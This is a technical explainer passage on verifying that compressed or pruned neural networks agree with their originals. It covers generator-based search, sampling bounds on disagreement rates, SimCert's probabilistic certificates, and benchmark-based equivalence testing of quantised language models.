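Nobody can write down constraints that separate pictures of digits from noise. One alternative is to use a generator h, a network trained on real images that turns a short list of numbers z into a new image. The solver then searches for a z with f(h(z)) ≠ g(h(z)). If h is a ReLU network, the search can still be complete, but the solver must handle the unstable units of three networks instead of two.

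Its proof covers only images that the generator h can produce. It may leave out unusual handwriting, where a tester would most expect trouble, and may produce shapes that aren't digits. Distance is also harder to interpret, because a small step in z can turn a 4 into a 9. Confidence-based equivalence, which Teuber and colleagues use to cover large parts of the input space, needs no generator but relies on the original network's confidence.

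### How near and how often

Even among realistic inputs, the distance to the nearest disagreement doesn't show how common disagreements are. Suppose the data point is at 0 and x is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. The pruned model g from before disagrees with f below −0.3, which is 20% of the range. Suppose another copy disagrees with f only between 0.01 and 0.010001. Its nearest disagreement is 30 times closer to the data point than g's, but it disagrees with f on only one input in a million. Someone worried about everyday errors would prefer this copy, though someone worried about an attacker might prefer g.

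Measuring how often two models disagree is much easier than finding the nearest disagreement. One runs both models on a random sample of inputs and counts, and no labels are necessary. Suppose 3,000 inputs produce no disagreement. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be

(1 − p)^3000.

If two models disagree on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement in 3,000 independently drawn inputs is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So if 3,000 such inputs produce no disagreement, the rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. In general, n inputs without a disagreement put the rate below about 3/n at that confidence, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million inputs.

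Sampling works for networks of any size, but the sample has to come from the same source as the inputs the models will receive. Even with a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million images a day could have up to 1,000 disagreements a day. The 3,000 inputs also provide no lower bound on the distance to the nearest disagreement, which may be very close to one of them. The compressed networks of Tian and colleagues had a low rate of disagreement on test images, but altering images on which the models agreed always produced a disagreement.

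The two approaches can be combined. Suppose a verifier proves, for each of 300 randomly chosen new images, that f and g agree everywhere within ε. Then, by the same calculation, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of future images have a disagreement within ε. This partly answers Geng and colleagues' criticism, because the conclusion covers new images whether or not they fall inside balls around old ones. Any timeout has to count as a possible disagreement, though, or the sample will be biased towards images that are easy to verify.

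### Proofs that allow some exceptions

SimCert proves a bound on how often two networks disagree, instead of estimating it from a sample. The user chooses a tolerance τ and a share γ, and the tool tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most τ on at least a share γ of the input region.

SimCert first tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, as NeuroDiff does. This gives two linear functions of the input, one always below the difference and one always above it. SimCert then treats the inputs as random and independent within their ranges. This assumption makes the mean and variance of each linear function easy to compute, and a standard inequality turns them into a bound on how often the function goes past τ.

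Earlier work on single networks used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how widely each input can vary. SimCert uses Bernstein's, which also takes the variance into account. The chance that a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is then at most

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where σ² is the variance and M is the largest possible deviation from the mean. A compressed network usually stays close to the original, so the variance of the difference should be small.

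In the paper's example, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. With τ = 0.5, a worst-case check on these bounds fails because the lower one reaches −0.54 at x = −1. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within τ for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. Both guarantees are very loose, since both bounds are within τ whenever x is above −0.56, which is 78% of the range. That direct calculation is easy with one input variable but much harder for images, where the inequalities are more useful.

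The tests on a pruned CIFAR-10 network let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and measured the largest radius for which each method could give its guarantee.

| Pruned | τ | All inputs (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs (Hoeffding) | 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

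At least on these networks, allowing exceptions for 0.01% of inputs therefore increased the radius only modestly, by 9% to 20% over the worst-case guarantee.

The share γ is a share of the volume of a box in which every pixel varies independently, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs don't. It concerns the size of the output difference, so the models may still choose different classes. It also can't replace a minimum distance, because nearly all the volume of such a box is far from its centre. With 30 pixels, the inputs within 73% of the radius make up less than 0.01% of the box, so a guarantee for 99.99% of the box could, by itself, leave out all of them. In the tests above, only the worst-case guarantee rules this out.

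### Compressed language models

The complete methods in the earlier sections have only been applied to networks far smaller than a modern language model. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 90,000 times the size of the small vision transformers that α,β-CROWN had great difficulty verifying. Li and colleagues, who built E-Globe, write that complete verifiers scale poorly to large networks, and SimCert doesn't handle transformers yet.

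Text also changes what "nearest" means. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so a natural distance is the number of tokens replaced. If there are 150,000 possible tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 15 million neighbours at distance one. Running both models on all of them would be a complete search, though it would take a lot of computation. At distance two there are about 10¹⁴ prompts, which is too many to try.

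People who compress language models rely on benchmark scores instead. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on the same questions, for models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that only one of the two models got right was 12%. The change in accuracy is smaller because gains and losses mostly cancel out in the total score. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they still differed in which questions they got right.

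Singh calculates how many questions an evaluation needs to show that two accuracies are within a margin m of each other. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, the number is

n = 2.4865² × d / m².

The test has two parts. One checks that the second model is not worse than the first by m or more, and the other checks that it is not better by m or more. The constant limits the risk of wrongly declaring two models equivalent to 5%. If their true accuracies are equal, each part has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Singh gives 80% as the chance of passing the whole test, but that would need a constant of 2.9264. One experiment compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, quantised with GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Their accuracies were 0.58 points apart, but d was 17.66%. For a margin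 of 2 points, the formula gives 6.183 × 0.1766 / 0.0004, or 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the experiment used. With 2.9264² in place of 6.183, it gives about 3,780.

This was the most extreme of eight comparisons in the experiment, so 2,730 questions isn't a general requirement. With the median d from the 1,707 comparisons, the requirement is 1,855 questions, or about 2,570 with the larger constant. Both numbers rise if the true accuracies differ at all, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many questions.

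Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had stated a margin in advance, and none published the individual answers needed to repeat the comparison. But of the 11 evaluations that gave enough information to judge their size, 10 had enough questions for a margin of 2 points with the smaller constant, and the other was borderline.

Passing such a test shows that two models have similar average accuracy, but not that they rarely disagree. The two versions of Qwen could have equal accuracy and still have one question in six that only one of them gets right. Their answers differed on even more questions, 28.7%, because two wrong answers can be different. Finding the nearest disagreement between models like these doesn't require a solver, because the benchmark questions they answer differently are already disagreements at distance zero.
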